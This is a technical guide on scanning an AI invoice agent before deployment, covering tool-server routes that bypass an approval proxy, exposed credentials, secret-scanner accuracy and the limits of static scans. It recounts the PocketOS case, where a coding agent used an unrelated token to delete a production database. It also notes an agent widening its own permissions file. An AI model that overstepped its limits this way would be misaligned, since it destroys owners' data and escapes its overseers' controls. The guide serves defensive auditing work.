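After the subtraction, the approver knows that the harness sends calls for seven integrations to the proxy. The tool servers behind the proxy may still accept calls from other clients, including a script that the agent writes. In the last step, the approver tests this from the agent's machine, with the agreement of each server's owner. The approver requests the list of tools directly from each server's address, without calling any of them.

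If no connection opens, the agent has no direct route from that machine. If the server requires a credential, the route exists, but the agent can use it only if it can read a credential that the server accepts. If the server returns its tool list, it may well accept calls too. The owner should confirm this on a test copy, since some servers show their tools to anyone and check credentials only when a client calls one. For the invoice agent, four of the seven servers can't be reached, two require a credential, and the finance server returns its list (illustrative). The agent could probably change a supplier's bank details there without leaving an entry in the proxy's log.

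Many MCP servers on the public internet require no authentication, so any client that can reach one can call its tools without going through a gateway. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening request, and kept those that answered as MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one false positive.

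That share doesn't measure how many business systems are left open, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer-management server, intended for internal use, that gave any client access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

A smaller study in July, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), gives a lower figure. It confirmed 464 servers in one round of scanning, and 106 of them (23%) exposed tools without any credential. The paper's headline number is that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant access through a login. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, so the paper overstates this result when it calls these servers unauthenticated. The true share of open servers is uncertain because the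 two studies found their servers in different ways and Padilla worked alone.

Neither study could include servers inside company networks, where most of the invoice agent's servers are. These could be better protected than public servers. They could also be worse protected, because a team may rely on the network to keep strangers out, which doesn't stop an agent already inside it. An approver can't infer anything about a particular server from the published rates and has to test each one.

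Addresses also go stale. Padilla found that 193 of those 464 servers had disappeared three days later. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Ox Security analysed servers listed in three public registries and found that more than 2% of their 5,095 host names no longer led anywhere. Some of these names were for sale, and whoever bought one could impersonate the old server and receive whatever an agent sent to it. The approver should confirm that every address in the inventory still leads to a server and that the expected organisation owns it.

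A scan that starts from one agent's files will also miss any tool server that those files don't mention but the agent's shell could find on the network. Microsoft's *MCP09*, a guide to unapproved tool servers on its Azure cloud, recommends blocking the deployment of any server without an approval tag and regularly querying for servers that are unapproved or have no owner. The query results are a useful second list to compare with the proxy's register.

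### What public configurations contain

The largest study of these files, *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), found something worth reviewing in about one setup in six. The study, from the software company Red Hat, ran a scanner called harness-eval on 3,171 public GitHub repositories in September 2026. The researchers started with 9,295 candidates from GitHub topics, curated lists and plug-in marketplaces, then removed copies, failed scans and repositories with too little configuration. That left 2,660 setups, which combine at least two types of component, such as skills and tool-server declarations, and 511 collections made up mainly of skills.

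The study counts three security exposures. The first is an unpinned package, a declaration that starts a tool server from a public package without fixing its version. The second is a broad execution grant, a setting that lets the agent run a whole class of commands, such as any Python program, without asking. The third is the same kind of advance approval, given by a skill.

| Exposure | Setups | Share of all 2,660 | Share of setups with the relevant component |
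|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned tool-server package | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 with MCP configuration |
| Broad execution grant in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 with hooks or settings |
| Broad advance approval in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 with skills |
| At least one of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

These results describe configuration exposures and do not count proxy bypasses. Kapner and colleagues did not examine whether anyone ran these setups behind a proxy. A pinned local tool server still bypasses a proxy that handles only networked servers, and an unpinned one may run behind a proxy that covers both local and networked servers. The researchers measured which declarations exist and used each harness's documentation to determine what they mean, but did not measure their effect in real deployments.

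The exposures still matter to an approver. If a package is unpinned, the tool server the approver examined in March may run different code in April, even though no file in the repository has changed. A broad execution grant lets shell commands run without approval, which removes the one check that might have stopped them. The repositories are a skewed sample because they are public projects that advertise their agent tooling, so a company's private configuration could look quite different.

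### The misread permission rule

In an early version of these results, harness-eval wrongly treated a grant to run `find` with any arguments as permission to run anything, a mistake any scan could make. The Unix program `find` searches for files, and one of its options runs another program on each file it finds. But according to Anthropic's documentation, such a grant doesn't cover the options that run commands or delete files, and Claude Code's manual mode still prompts the user about them.

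Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings when they discovered this, 36 from settings and 26 from skills. The number of affected setups fell from 503 to 488 across the six categories that the study reports, which include three kinds of formatting fault. The effect on the total was small, but it is worrying that the second program the researchers wrote to check the scanner's findings independently did not catch the error. The same team had built both programs on the same misunderstanding.

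Other settings can mislead a scan in the same way. Before version 2.1.257, a line in a project file could switch Claude Code into a mode that skips permission prompts. The line no longer has any effect, so a scan that flags it may overstate what the agent can do. A scan can also understate it. Anthropic warns that a grant for `devbox run`, which starts commands inside a development environment, approves whatever command follows, including one that deletes files. A scan rule about permissions is therefore valid only for a particular harness and version. Before relying on a rule, the approver should read the documentation for that version and, for a grant that matters, test a harmless command that should be allowed under the rule.

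### What a static finding can establish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an investigator can later reconstruct what an agent did and who was responsible. Its example is an agent that reads customer records and sends email. Before deployment, a static scan (one that reads code and configuration without running them) could flag that the email skill keeps no structured log, that the customer query has no place for a human approval, and that no signature or fixed version protects the skill's origin. None of these findings proves that a violation will happen. The paper rates static detection as partial support for all five properties an audit requires, because properties visible in the files may not hold at runtime.

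That seems right for bypass paths too. The payment library in the helper script proves that a direct route exists in the code, but the scan can't show whether the agent will ever run the script or whether a firewall would block the connection.

The paper also reports an Agent Audit scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% fell under tool misuse, in which a tool function accepts unchecked input from the model. This matters even for tools behind the proxy, because if a registered tool passes whatever text it receives to a command line, the agent has a second shell, and the proxy can inspect only the text of the request.

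Nian and colleagues' claim that the scan is a conservative lower bound on security gaps in public agent code is hard to accept as stated. The paper doesn't report that anyone checked the scanner's output by hand, and only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Three of the researchers also built the scanner. The scan does give an approver a realistic idea of the workload, since it produced about 100 findings per project, far more than a team can treat as equally urgent.

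### Ranking the findings

Scanners usually attach a score to each finding. Zhang and colleagues sort findings by confidence, or how likely each is to be real, and mark those scoring 0.92 or more "block" and the rest scoring 0.60 or more "warn". A confidence score is easy to misread because it doesn't show how much harm the problem could do. An approver needs to know that too, because a probable route to the payment provider deserves attention before a certain fault in a log format.

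An overall score for the agent is even less useful. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a structured inventory of an agent's powers and computes a risk score from six inputs: autonomy, the most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, persistent memory and weak governance. Of the 13 open-source agents scored, one was rated high risk and the other 12 fell between low and high. That scale is too coarse to base a release decision on, and Dutta and Moharir say its thresholds need human calibration. The six inputs are still a good checklist for assessing a single finding.

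The harm an integration outside the proxy can do depends mostly on what it can change and whether anyone could reverse the change. The approver should then consider whether the agent already has the authority to use the integration, whether outsiders can influence its input, and whether another control would block it. Kapner and colleagues suggest a broadly similar review order, with execution grants and unpinned packages before formatting faults, though the order depends on the deployment's sandboxing and credentials.

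Local tool servers are harder to rank because their names give little indication of what they can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that reads a server's code and tool descriptions, reports high-risk capabilities, and can run the server in a sandbox to verify them. A text-recognition server, for example, has to read image files, but one that can also start programs or open network connections belongs much higher on the list.

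Findings can also be more serious in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 tool servers for flaws, and 8,422 of its 27,123 reported findings (31%) involved a chain of tools, including some where each tool looked harmless alone. The scanner relies partly on a language model, so the exact share is doubtful. The invoice agent's helper script, for example, would be a smaller problem if nothing could start it, but the shell can, and the permission grant means that nobody has to approve the command.

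The approver might use these considerations to rank the invoice agent's findings as in the illustrative list below. The list has six entries because the finance server is registered but also responds to direct requests.

| Rank | Finding | Why it ranks here | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment library in the helper script | Pays any amount, and the €5,000 rule never applies | Blocks release |
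| 2 | Built-in shell | Can start the helper script or any new program | Blocks release |
| 3 | Finance server answers directly | Could let the agent redirect later payments by changing bank details | Blocks release |
| 4 | Nightly job | Reaches the bank server directly and loads new tool servers without a prompt | Blocks release |
| 5 | Tax-number lookup | Unpinned package with network access, so its code can change after approval | Blocks release until pinned and registered |
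| 6 | Text recognition | Fixed version, reads one folder, no network access | Exception |

### Recording an exception

Some findings aren't worth fixing before release. Routing the text-recognition server through the proxy would take work, and the server can do little harm as configured. But the approval rests on that configuration, so the record has to include it. An exception for this server might read:

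- Finding: local text-recognition server, not registered with the proxy.
- Reason: it reads the invoice folder and returns text.
- Conditions: the package version stays fixed, and the server has no network access.
- Owner: the manager of the accounts-payable system.
- Expiry: 90 days, or earlier if the launch command, package or permissions change.

The person who accepts the risk should be the one who would be held accountable for the loss, and should not be the agent's developer. It's also sensible to decide in advance which findings nobody may accept. For the invoice agent, a direct route to payments is an obvious candidate.

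Scanners offer quicker ways to silence a finding, but these can hide too much. Agent Audit lets a team switch off individual rules or compare a scan with an earlier baseline so that developers see only new findings. Both features help when a team first runs a scanner on old code and would otherwise face hundreds of warnings. But a team that switched off a rule against unregistered local servers to accept text recognition would also stop getting warnings about the tax-number lookup. And if the team used its first scan of the invoice agent as the baseline, all five uncontrolled integrations would count as existing findings and the next build would pass.

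### A rule that blocks release

The decision shouldn't depend on who happens to be reading the report on the day. Agent Audit can make an automated build fail when a finding reaches a chosen severity, and Zhang and colleagues measured scans of about a second for 25,000 lines of code, which is fast enough to run on every change. Severity alone doesn't capture what the approver has learned, however. A rule for the invoice agent could refuse release in any of these cases:

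- An uncontrolled integration can move money, change a business record, send data outside or run arbitrary code, and has no valid exception.
- A registered tool server answers the agent directly without a credential.
- An integration in the inventory has no owner, or its outcome is still "unknown".
- The scan failed, or could not read one of the files it was meant to read.
- The inventory differs from the one that the approver last accepted.

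The fourth condition makes the rule fail-closed. Without it, a scanner that crashed on an unfamiliar file format would report no findings, and the build would go ahead.

For the last condition, Dutta and Moharir provide a tool that compares two versions of an agent's inventory. They made 33 changes to their 13 inventories, such as adding a tool, raising the agent's autonomy or removing an approval step, and the tool identified all 33 correctly. That result was close to certain, because they made the changes in the same structured records that the tool compares. A developer may add an integration and forget to update the record. The build should therefore generate the inventory from the agent's files each time, and people should fill in only what the files can't supply, such as the owner and the reason for an exception.

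## Scanning for exposed credentials

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The agent found an infrastructure token in a file and used it in one direct call to the API of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent could already reach Railway from its shell, so it needed only a token with permission to delete the database.

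### Two accounts of the PocketOS deletion

Many details come only from the company's founder. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane had not known that it could also delete volumes. Crane also published the agent's written explanation, in which the agent admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation was written after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

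Railway confirmed on its blog that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that the backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable, and PocketOS could have chosen a token limited to one workspace or project, though the steps for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Crane still has a point about token powers, because the narrower tokens limit where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions no token for domain management alone.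 Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay.

Reports also disagree about the date of the deletion. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a news report, gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane, writing that Saturday, says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes the date Friday 24 April.

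A scan before the agent started work could have produced four findings:

- The agent could read a file that contained a working Railway token.
- The token covered the whole account, although PocketOS used it only for domains.
- The agent's shell could reach Railway's API directly.
- That API deleted volumes at once, with no way to undo it.

A secret scanner, which searches files for keys and passwords, might have produced the first finding but would not have produced the second. PocketOS's records would have described the key as a domain token. The approver has to find out from the issuer what a key permits, regardless of why its owner created it. The scan for integrations covers the third finding, and Railway had documented the fourth. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes the API documentation's warning that such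 a deletion is permanent.

### How a scanner recognises a key

Many keys have a known format, so a scanner can find them with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, a key for the email service SendGrid starts with "SG.", followed by groups of 22 and 43 characters. Patterns this specific raise few false alarms, but the scanner needs one for each type of key, and each pattern has to match the key regardless of the surrounding text.

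Scanners can miss a credential because of the text around it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed dummy credentials in different contexts and ran three scanners on them. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a widely used scanner, could detect nine of the ten credential types, but it missed six of those nine when a program passed the key directly to a function. Its rules for those six listed the characters that may follow a key, and omitted both the closing parenthesis and the ampersand, which often follows a key in a web address. In Mishra's own scanner, the SendGrid rule failed if the key ended in a hyphen, which happens to one key in 64 because the last character is one of 64 equally likely symbols.

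An approver can look for such gaps by planting dummy keys in copies of the agent's files, in every form the files use, and checking whether the scanner reports them.

Scanners look for keys without a distinctive format by measuring how random a string is, usually with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by its i-th distinct character. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a 32-digit hexadecimal key in which each of the 16 digits appears twice scores 4. A scanner that relied on entropy alone would flag many harmless strings, such as file hashes, which can also score 4, and would miss memorable passwords made of ordinary words, which score much lower than random keys.

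Context helps tell these apart. A random string assigned to a variable called "api_key" is more likely to be a credential than one in a list of file fingerprints. Some credentials also come in pairs. In Mishra's tests, the scanner TruffleHog always reported an Amazon access key with its matching secret beside it, and never reported one alone.

### How much scanners miss

Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that are real credentials, and recall is the share of the real credentials that it finds. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, measured both for nine scanners, using 194 credentials from the web applications of one organisation. These five found the most:

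| Scanner | Credentials found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 41.1% | 32.0% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78.4% | 20.6% |

TruffleHog's reports were usually correct, but it missed almost two-thirds of the credentials. SecretFinder found nearly as many credentials as TruffleHog but raised 1,402 false alarms, because its patterns also matched the fingerprints and internal identifiers common in modern web code.

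The top row is doubtful. It shows SecretSifter finding 151 of the 194 credentials, but the paper's breakdown by credential type shows it finding 189. Gorijala, who wrote SecretSifter, attributes the difference to credentials that count under several types. However, the totals for the types add up to exactly 194, so no credential was counted twice. The breakdown also contradicts the paper's main finding, that all nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials, because it shows SecretSifter missing only five. The other rows are consistent with the breakdown.

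The sample also explains some of the low recall. It included 54 keys for a single Microsoft product, and most scanners had no rule for them. Another 37 credentials were encrypted, with the decryption key in the same code. Only SecretSifter found any of these, although anyone who can read the code, including an agent, can decrypt them. The percentages may not apply to an agent's files, because Gorijala examined what the applications sent to browsers, including credentials that appear only after the build.

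Gorijala gave four of the scanners, including TruffleHog, six extra rules for formats common in the sample. TruffleHog's recall on a subset of 129 credentials rose from 7.0% to 49.6%, which is the most useful result for an approver. An organisation that issues keys in its own format should write a rule for it before relying on any scanner.

Recall was higher on Mishra's dummy credentials, at 60% for TruffleHog and 80% or 90% for Gitleaks, depending on how realistic the dummies were. Each scanner found either every sample of a type or none, so the 400 samples amount to only ten observations, and Mishra seems right not to rank the scanners on them.

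Language models may reduce the false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model to separate secrets from harmless strings among those that patterns had already flagged. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985 on a test set of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. That score doesn't count secrets that the patterns missed, and harmless strings may be far more common in an agent's files than in the test set. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) calls for re-evaluating such models because of data leakage, in which test material also appears in the training data and inflates the score.

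Low precision wastes the approver's time, but low recall is more dangerous because nobody reviews a key that the scanner missed. The approver should also ask the developers which credentials the agent uses, and treat any that the scanner missed as evidence of a missing rule.

### Checking whether a key still works

Some scanners can test a suspected key by using it in a harmless request to its issuer, such as one for the account's name. If the issuer accepts the key, the finding is not a false alarm. A developer who has ignored many doubtful warnings is also more likely to act on one about a key that is confirmed to work.

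One objection to automatically checking whether exposed credentials still work is that teams tend to fix only those the check confirms. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report from a company that sells secret scanning, such a team would ignore 46% of critical secrets because no automatic check exists for them. These typically include passwords, private keys and tokens for in-house systems. GitGuardian also rates about 10% of working keys as low-impact, such as those for test accounts.

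GitGuardian sells risk scoring as the alternative, so it has a commercial interest here. Of 1.3 million secrets that it couldn't check, it rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high-risk, together about 7.5%. Teams take the shortcut because a company with that many findings can't examine each one by hand. A single agent might have a few dozen, so the approver can check them all.

A live check also uses the key, so it leaves an entry in the issuer's log and may set off an alarm. Some keys have no harmless request to try. The approver should get the owner's agreement first and use only a read-only request that the issuer documents.

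If an issuer accepts a key only from the agent's network address, a scanner running elsewhere will get an error even though the key works for the agent. The approver should therefore run the check from the agent's machine and record the result as accepted, rejected or unknown. The approver should treat a key with an unknown result as live until someone learns otherwise.

### Where to look

The search can start with the files collected in the scan for integrations, but a key can be anywhere the agent's account can read. The table lists the main places, with illustrative counts for the invoice agent. Each string counts once, under the first place where the scan found it.

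| Place | Why a key may be there | Matches | Real credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Tool servers and scheduled jobs need keys to connect | 9 | 4 |
| Environment variables | Programs that the harness starts usually inherit them | 5 | 3 |
| Skills and their scripts | A developer wrote the key into the code | 4 | 2 |
| Repository history | Earlier versions keep what later ones delete | 8 | 3 |
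| Logs and shell history | A program or user wrote the key out in full | 7 | 1 |
| Container images | An earlier layer keeps a file that a later one removes | 5 | 1 |
| Tool output and session transcripts | The harness passed the key to the model | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 15 |

Tool-server declarations deserve particular attention because setup guides for popular servers often tell users to put a key in the file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it detected them. The true share may be higher, since the rest could include working keys that GitGuardian couldn't check. GitGuardian doesn't report how many files it examined, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is.

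Agents normally connect with fixed keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. If a scan finds no keys for an agent with a dozen integrations, the approver should first suspect that the scan missed them.

Other software on the machine makes copies of credentials. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that leaves credentials unencrypted in easily guessed places, including standard settings folders and application logs. On a shared machine, other users may be able to read these files, and a backup program may upload them to cloud storage.

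Container images also need their own scan. GitGuardian found 23,000 secrets in images from registries unintentionally left open to the internet, and 15% of them worked. In code repositories on self-hosted GitLab servers exposed the same way, it found 57,000 secrets, of which 12% worked.

Some keys never enter a file. In GitGuardian's data on leaks inside companies, 28% of incidents in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while fixing urgent problems. The invoice agent reads a ticket system and a chat channel. If a colleague pastes a database password into a ticket, the agent can receive it through a call that the proxy has checked and allowed.

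### Keys that programs print

A skill can obtain a key safely and still expose it at runtime. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. The researchers searched the skills' text and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with Claude Code and dummy keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material it had to read. Each dummy key carried a unique marker, so the researchers could trace a leak to the skill that caused it.

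Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed a problem in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 were due to carelessness and 83 were malicious.

The careless skills had 1,371 flaws. Chen and colleagues attribute 1,007 (73.5%) to debug logging, although this category also includes keys that appear in API responses. Typically, a developer prints a token during testing and forgets to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on a screen or in a log, but an agent's harness adds whatever the program prints to the model's context, so the model can repeat the token in an email or use it in a command.

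In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the problem involved both the written instructions and the code. For example, one malicious skill was described as a weather forecast tool, but its code sent the user's credential file to an outside address. A reviewer needs the description to judge such code, because sending a key to a server may be exactly what the user wants.

The text search by Chen and colleagues flagged only 309 skills, so at least 88 of these 397 cases became candidates through the code search alone. A conventional scanner can therefore find some of these skills, and a person or a language model can then compare each one with its description. Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they say that only joint analysis can detect the leaks. They may also have missed some, because their code search covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and didn't follow a key from one variable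 to another.

An approver can run the invoice agent on sample invoices in a test environment, with a marked dummy key in place of each real one, and then search the session transcripts, logs and outgoing messages for the markers. This can find leaks that a search of the files would miss, but only in the tasks that the test includes.

### Ranking the invoice agent's keys

Of the scan's 40 matches, 25 are harmless strings such as file fingerprints and placeholder values from setup guides. The other 15 are real credentials, which gives a precision of 37.5%. The scan's recall is unknown, but if it were as low as TruffleHog's in Gorijala's test, the scan would have missed about 26 other real credentials on the agent's machine.

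Live checks show that four of the 15 keys still work. The issuers rejected eight, and no live check exists for the other three. The approver ranks the keys first by what each one permits and then by whether the agent can use it without the proxy. The table lists the four live keys and the most serious of the three unchecked ones (all illustrative).

| Rank | Key and location | What it permits | Route without the proxy | Live check |
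|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment provider's key, in the month-end helper script | Payments of any amount | Yes, straight to the provider | Accepted |
| 2 | Bank server's token, in the nightly job's settings | Reading statements and making payments | Yes, straight to the tool server | Accepted |
| 3 | Mailbox token, in an environment variable | Reading and sending the accounts team's email | Yes, straight to the tool server | Accepted |
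| 4 | Ledger database password, in an old image layer | Changing accounting records | None from the agent's machine | Unknown |
| 5 | Exchange-rate key, in repository history | Looking up exchange rates | Yes, straight to the provider | Accepted |

The team made the same mistake with the bank server's token as was made at PocketOS. They created the token so that the nightly job could read bank statements, but it also works for the payment tool on the same server. The nightly job ranked fourth among the uncontrolled integrations when the approver knew only that it could reach the bank server, but it now belongs near the top because its token also gives access to payments.

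The ledger password ranks above the exchange-rate key even though nobody has confirmed that the password works. If it does, and someone opens the database to the agent's machine, the agent could change the company's accounts. The worst likely result of misusing the exchange-rate key is a larger bill from the provider. A team that fixed only confirmed keys would have replaced the exchange-rate key and left the password unchanged.

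### Revoking and replacing a key

Deleting the payment key from the helper script would not stop the provider from accepting it. The key would also remain in the repository's history and in every copy that anyone has made. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed hardcoded keys from their repositories, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by credential-stealing malware and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

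Keys seldom stop working by themselves. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says teams leave keys active because they are afraid of breaking whatever depends on them, which is often reasonable. For example, if the payment tool server uses the same payment key as the invoice agent, revoking it without warning would stop every supplier payment.

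The replacement therefore needs an order:

1. Find every program that uses the key, from the provider's log as well as the code.
2. Create a new key with only the permissions that the payment tool server needs, and store it where the agent's account can't read it, for example in a credential broker. The helper script doesn't get one.
3. Switch the tool server to the new key and confirm that an ordinary payment still goes through the proxy.
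4. Revoke the old key at the provider, and repeat the live check to make sure that the provider now rejects it.
5. Compare the provider's list of payments with the proxy's log, going back to the day the key first appeared in the script.
6. Delete the old key from the script and any other files that still contain it, so that later scans don't report it again.

If there is any sign that someone has misused the old key, the team should revoke it first, even if that stops supplier payments until the new key is in place.

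## What a scan before deployment cannot see

Both scans of the invoice agent worked from files. They found the payment library, the nightly job and 15 credentials because each was in a file on the day the approver looked. An approver who releases the agent on that evidence assumes that the harness interprets those files as the scanner did, and that the running agent will do only what the files describe.

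### Declared, loaded and used

For any integration, an approver can ask three questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Can a static scan settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a declaration exist? | The agent's files | Yes, for the files and formats it covers |
| How does the harness interpret it? | Documentation for the exact version, or a check on the installed harness | Partly |
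| Does the running agent use it? | A record of what the agent did | No |

Misinterpreting a configuration entry can make the inventory too long or too short. If the entry for a tool server has a web address but no connection type, Claude Code treats it as a faulty local server and skips it, according to Anthropic. A scanner that counts the entry reports an integration the agent doesn't have. On the other hand, Claude Code's list marks an unapproved server from a project file as "pending approval", but a non-interactive run like the nightly job loads it anyway. The misread `find` grant in the Red Hat study was also an interpretation error, because the scanner had found the right line.

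The documentation that scan rules are based on also changes quickly. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) compares Claude Code's documentation on 23 August with the version on 12 November. In those 81 days Anthropic added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203.

A live server's list of its tools is better evidence than a file, but it is still only the server's own description of them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) requested this list from 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry. The connection failed for 4,318 of them, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Only 3.1% of the 98,291 tools were labeled as destructive. The study called none of the tools, so its results don't show how many of the others can delete or overwrite something.

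### Connections that appear after the scan

An agent's tools can change while it runs. When a tool server finishes connecting partway through a session, Claude Code offers its tools to the model on the next request. When an administrator adds a server to the organisation's managed settings, running interactive sessions connect to it without a restart. However, Anthropic says that a non-interactive run keeps a removed server until the run ends. If the invoice agent's harness works the same way, an administrator who removed such a server at 2:05 a.m. would not stop the nightly job from using it.

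Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, took an inventory from inside one coding agent and found that only 30% of its tools were visible at the start of a session. But the visible tools included a shell, which already let the agent produce every effect in the inventory. Banning every named tool for an effect would still have left five of ten effects available through the shell. These figures describe a single agent, but they suggest that an approver who has recorded an open shell gains little from looking for every tool that might appear later.

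The shell also lets the agent write new code. After the scan, the invoice agent could write a Python program that contacts an unfamiliar service, and the scan can't include a program that doesn't exist yet. The scan can find what such a program would need: the shell, permission to run any Python program, readable keys and an open network. The approver should treat these conditions as the finding and not try to predict the programs.

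Some settings come from the user's machine. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes configuration in three layers (user, project and organisation), where a project can't override the organisation's constraints. Claude Code is less strict about tool servers. By default, it merges the lists of allowed servers from every layer, including the user's, so a user can permit a server that the organisation left out. A separate setting makes Claude Code use only the organisation's list. A scan that finds this list but doesn't check that setting could report a restriction that any user can lift.

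A vendor may supply connections too. The desktop version of Claude passes some connectors directly into a session's process, and the file an administrator uses to fix the set of tool servers has no effect on them. The administrator controls them from the organisation's settings on claude.ai. The approver therefore needs a list of these connections from the vendor's console as well as the files on the machine.

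An upgrade after deployment can change which servers load even if nobody edits a file. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked every server in an administrator's fixed set against the list of allowed servers, if there was one. Newer versions skip that check for most of them. If an administrator relied on the check to block a server, that server starts loading when a user first launches the new version, "with no prompt or notice".

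The agent may also change its own settings. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which an agent program's shell writes a more permissive value into the program's permissions file, though the paper marks this as believed. For the invoice agent, the approver can check whether the agent's account can write to the harness's settings.

### Keys that enter after the scanner has finished

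A repository with no secrets can still produce an agent that contains them, because build systems often insert keys later. Gorijala examined about 2,000 web applications and similar assets in one organisation and found that 113 of them (5.65%) sent at least one working credential to visitors' browsers.

The paper describes four ways a key can enter an application too late for the scanner to find it. A build tool can copy it from the build machine's environment into the finished code. A deployment pipeline can replace a harmless placeholder with it. The application can fetch it with its configuration after starting, or a third-party script can bring its own key. In Gorijala's fifth path, the scanner reports the key, but the developers suppress the alert despite knowing that the key is real, perhaps because they lack the time or authority to redesign the application.

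The table applies Gorijala's timing of web credentials to the invoice agent. The last two columns are an adaptation, with illustrative examples.

| Stage | Credential in the web product? | Equivalent for the invoice agent | What to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | No, or only a placeholder | Code, skills and settings files | Every commit |
| Pipeline's variable store | No, the build service holds it | Payment key in the build service | Who and what can read the store |
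| Build output | Yes | Container image | Every layer of the image |
| Third-party code | Yes | Plug-in that comes with its own key | The installed package |
| Deployed copy | Yes | Production machine | Files and environment variables that the agent's account can read |
| Configuration fetched at run time | Yes | Token that the harness downloads when it starts | The machine after start-up |

A key added after the scan can be exposed in more places in an agent than on a website. Gorijala left out keys that stay on the server because a website's visitors can't read them. The invoice agent runs on the server, so a key in an environment variable is an exposed credential as soon as the agent's shell can read it.

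The study shows that late keys exist but not how common they are. Gorijala says that all 113 applications had got past the scanning controls in place, but gives no count for each path. For the two cases it examines most closely, the paper does not say whether those controls ran or how well they were configured. Of the 113 applications, 75 used Angular, a web framework that can take production settings from a source file. Teams often commit that file, in which case a repository scan could have caught the key. Most of the applications also shared a build pipeline, so a single bad template could account for many of them.

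### A scanner tested against tampered servers

Some scanners look for signs of an attack in a tool server. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one from Cisco that reads the descriptions and input formats of a server's tools. They used its ten built-in sets of text-matching rules, without its optional language-model analysis, on recorded agent sessions. To create the sessions, they had modified 31 real third-party servers to imitate compromised packages, then run an agent with them in containers.

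The comparison covered 1,871 sessions with a tool server. The attack took effect in 731 of them, and the scanner flagged 116 of those (15.9%). It also flagged 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions, so its flags were almost no help in telling whether an attack had taken effect.

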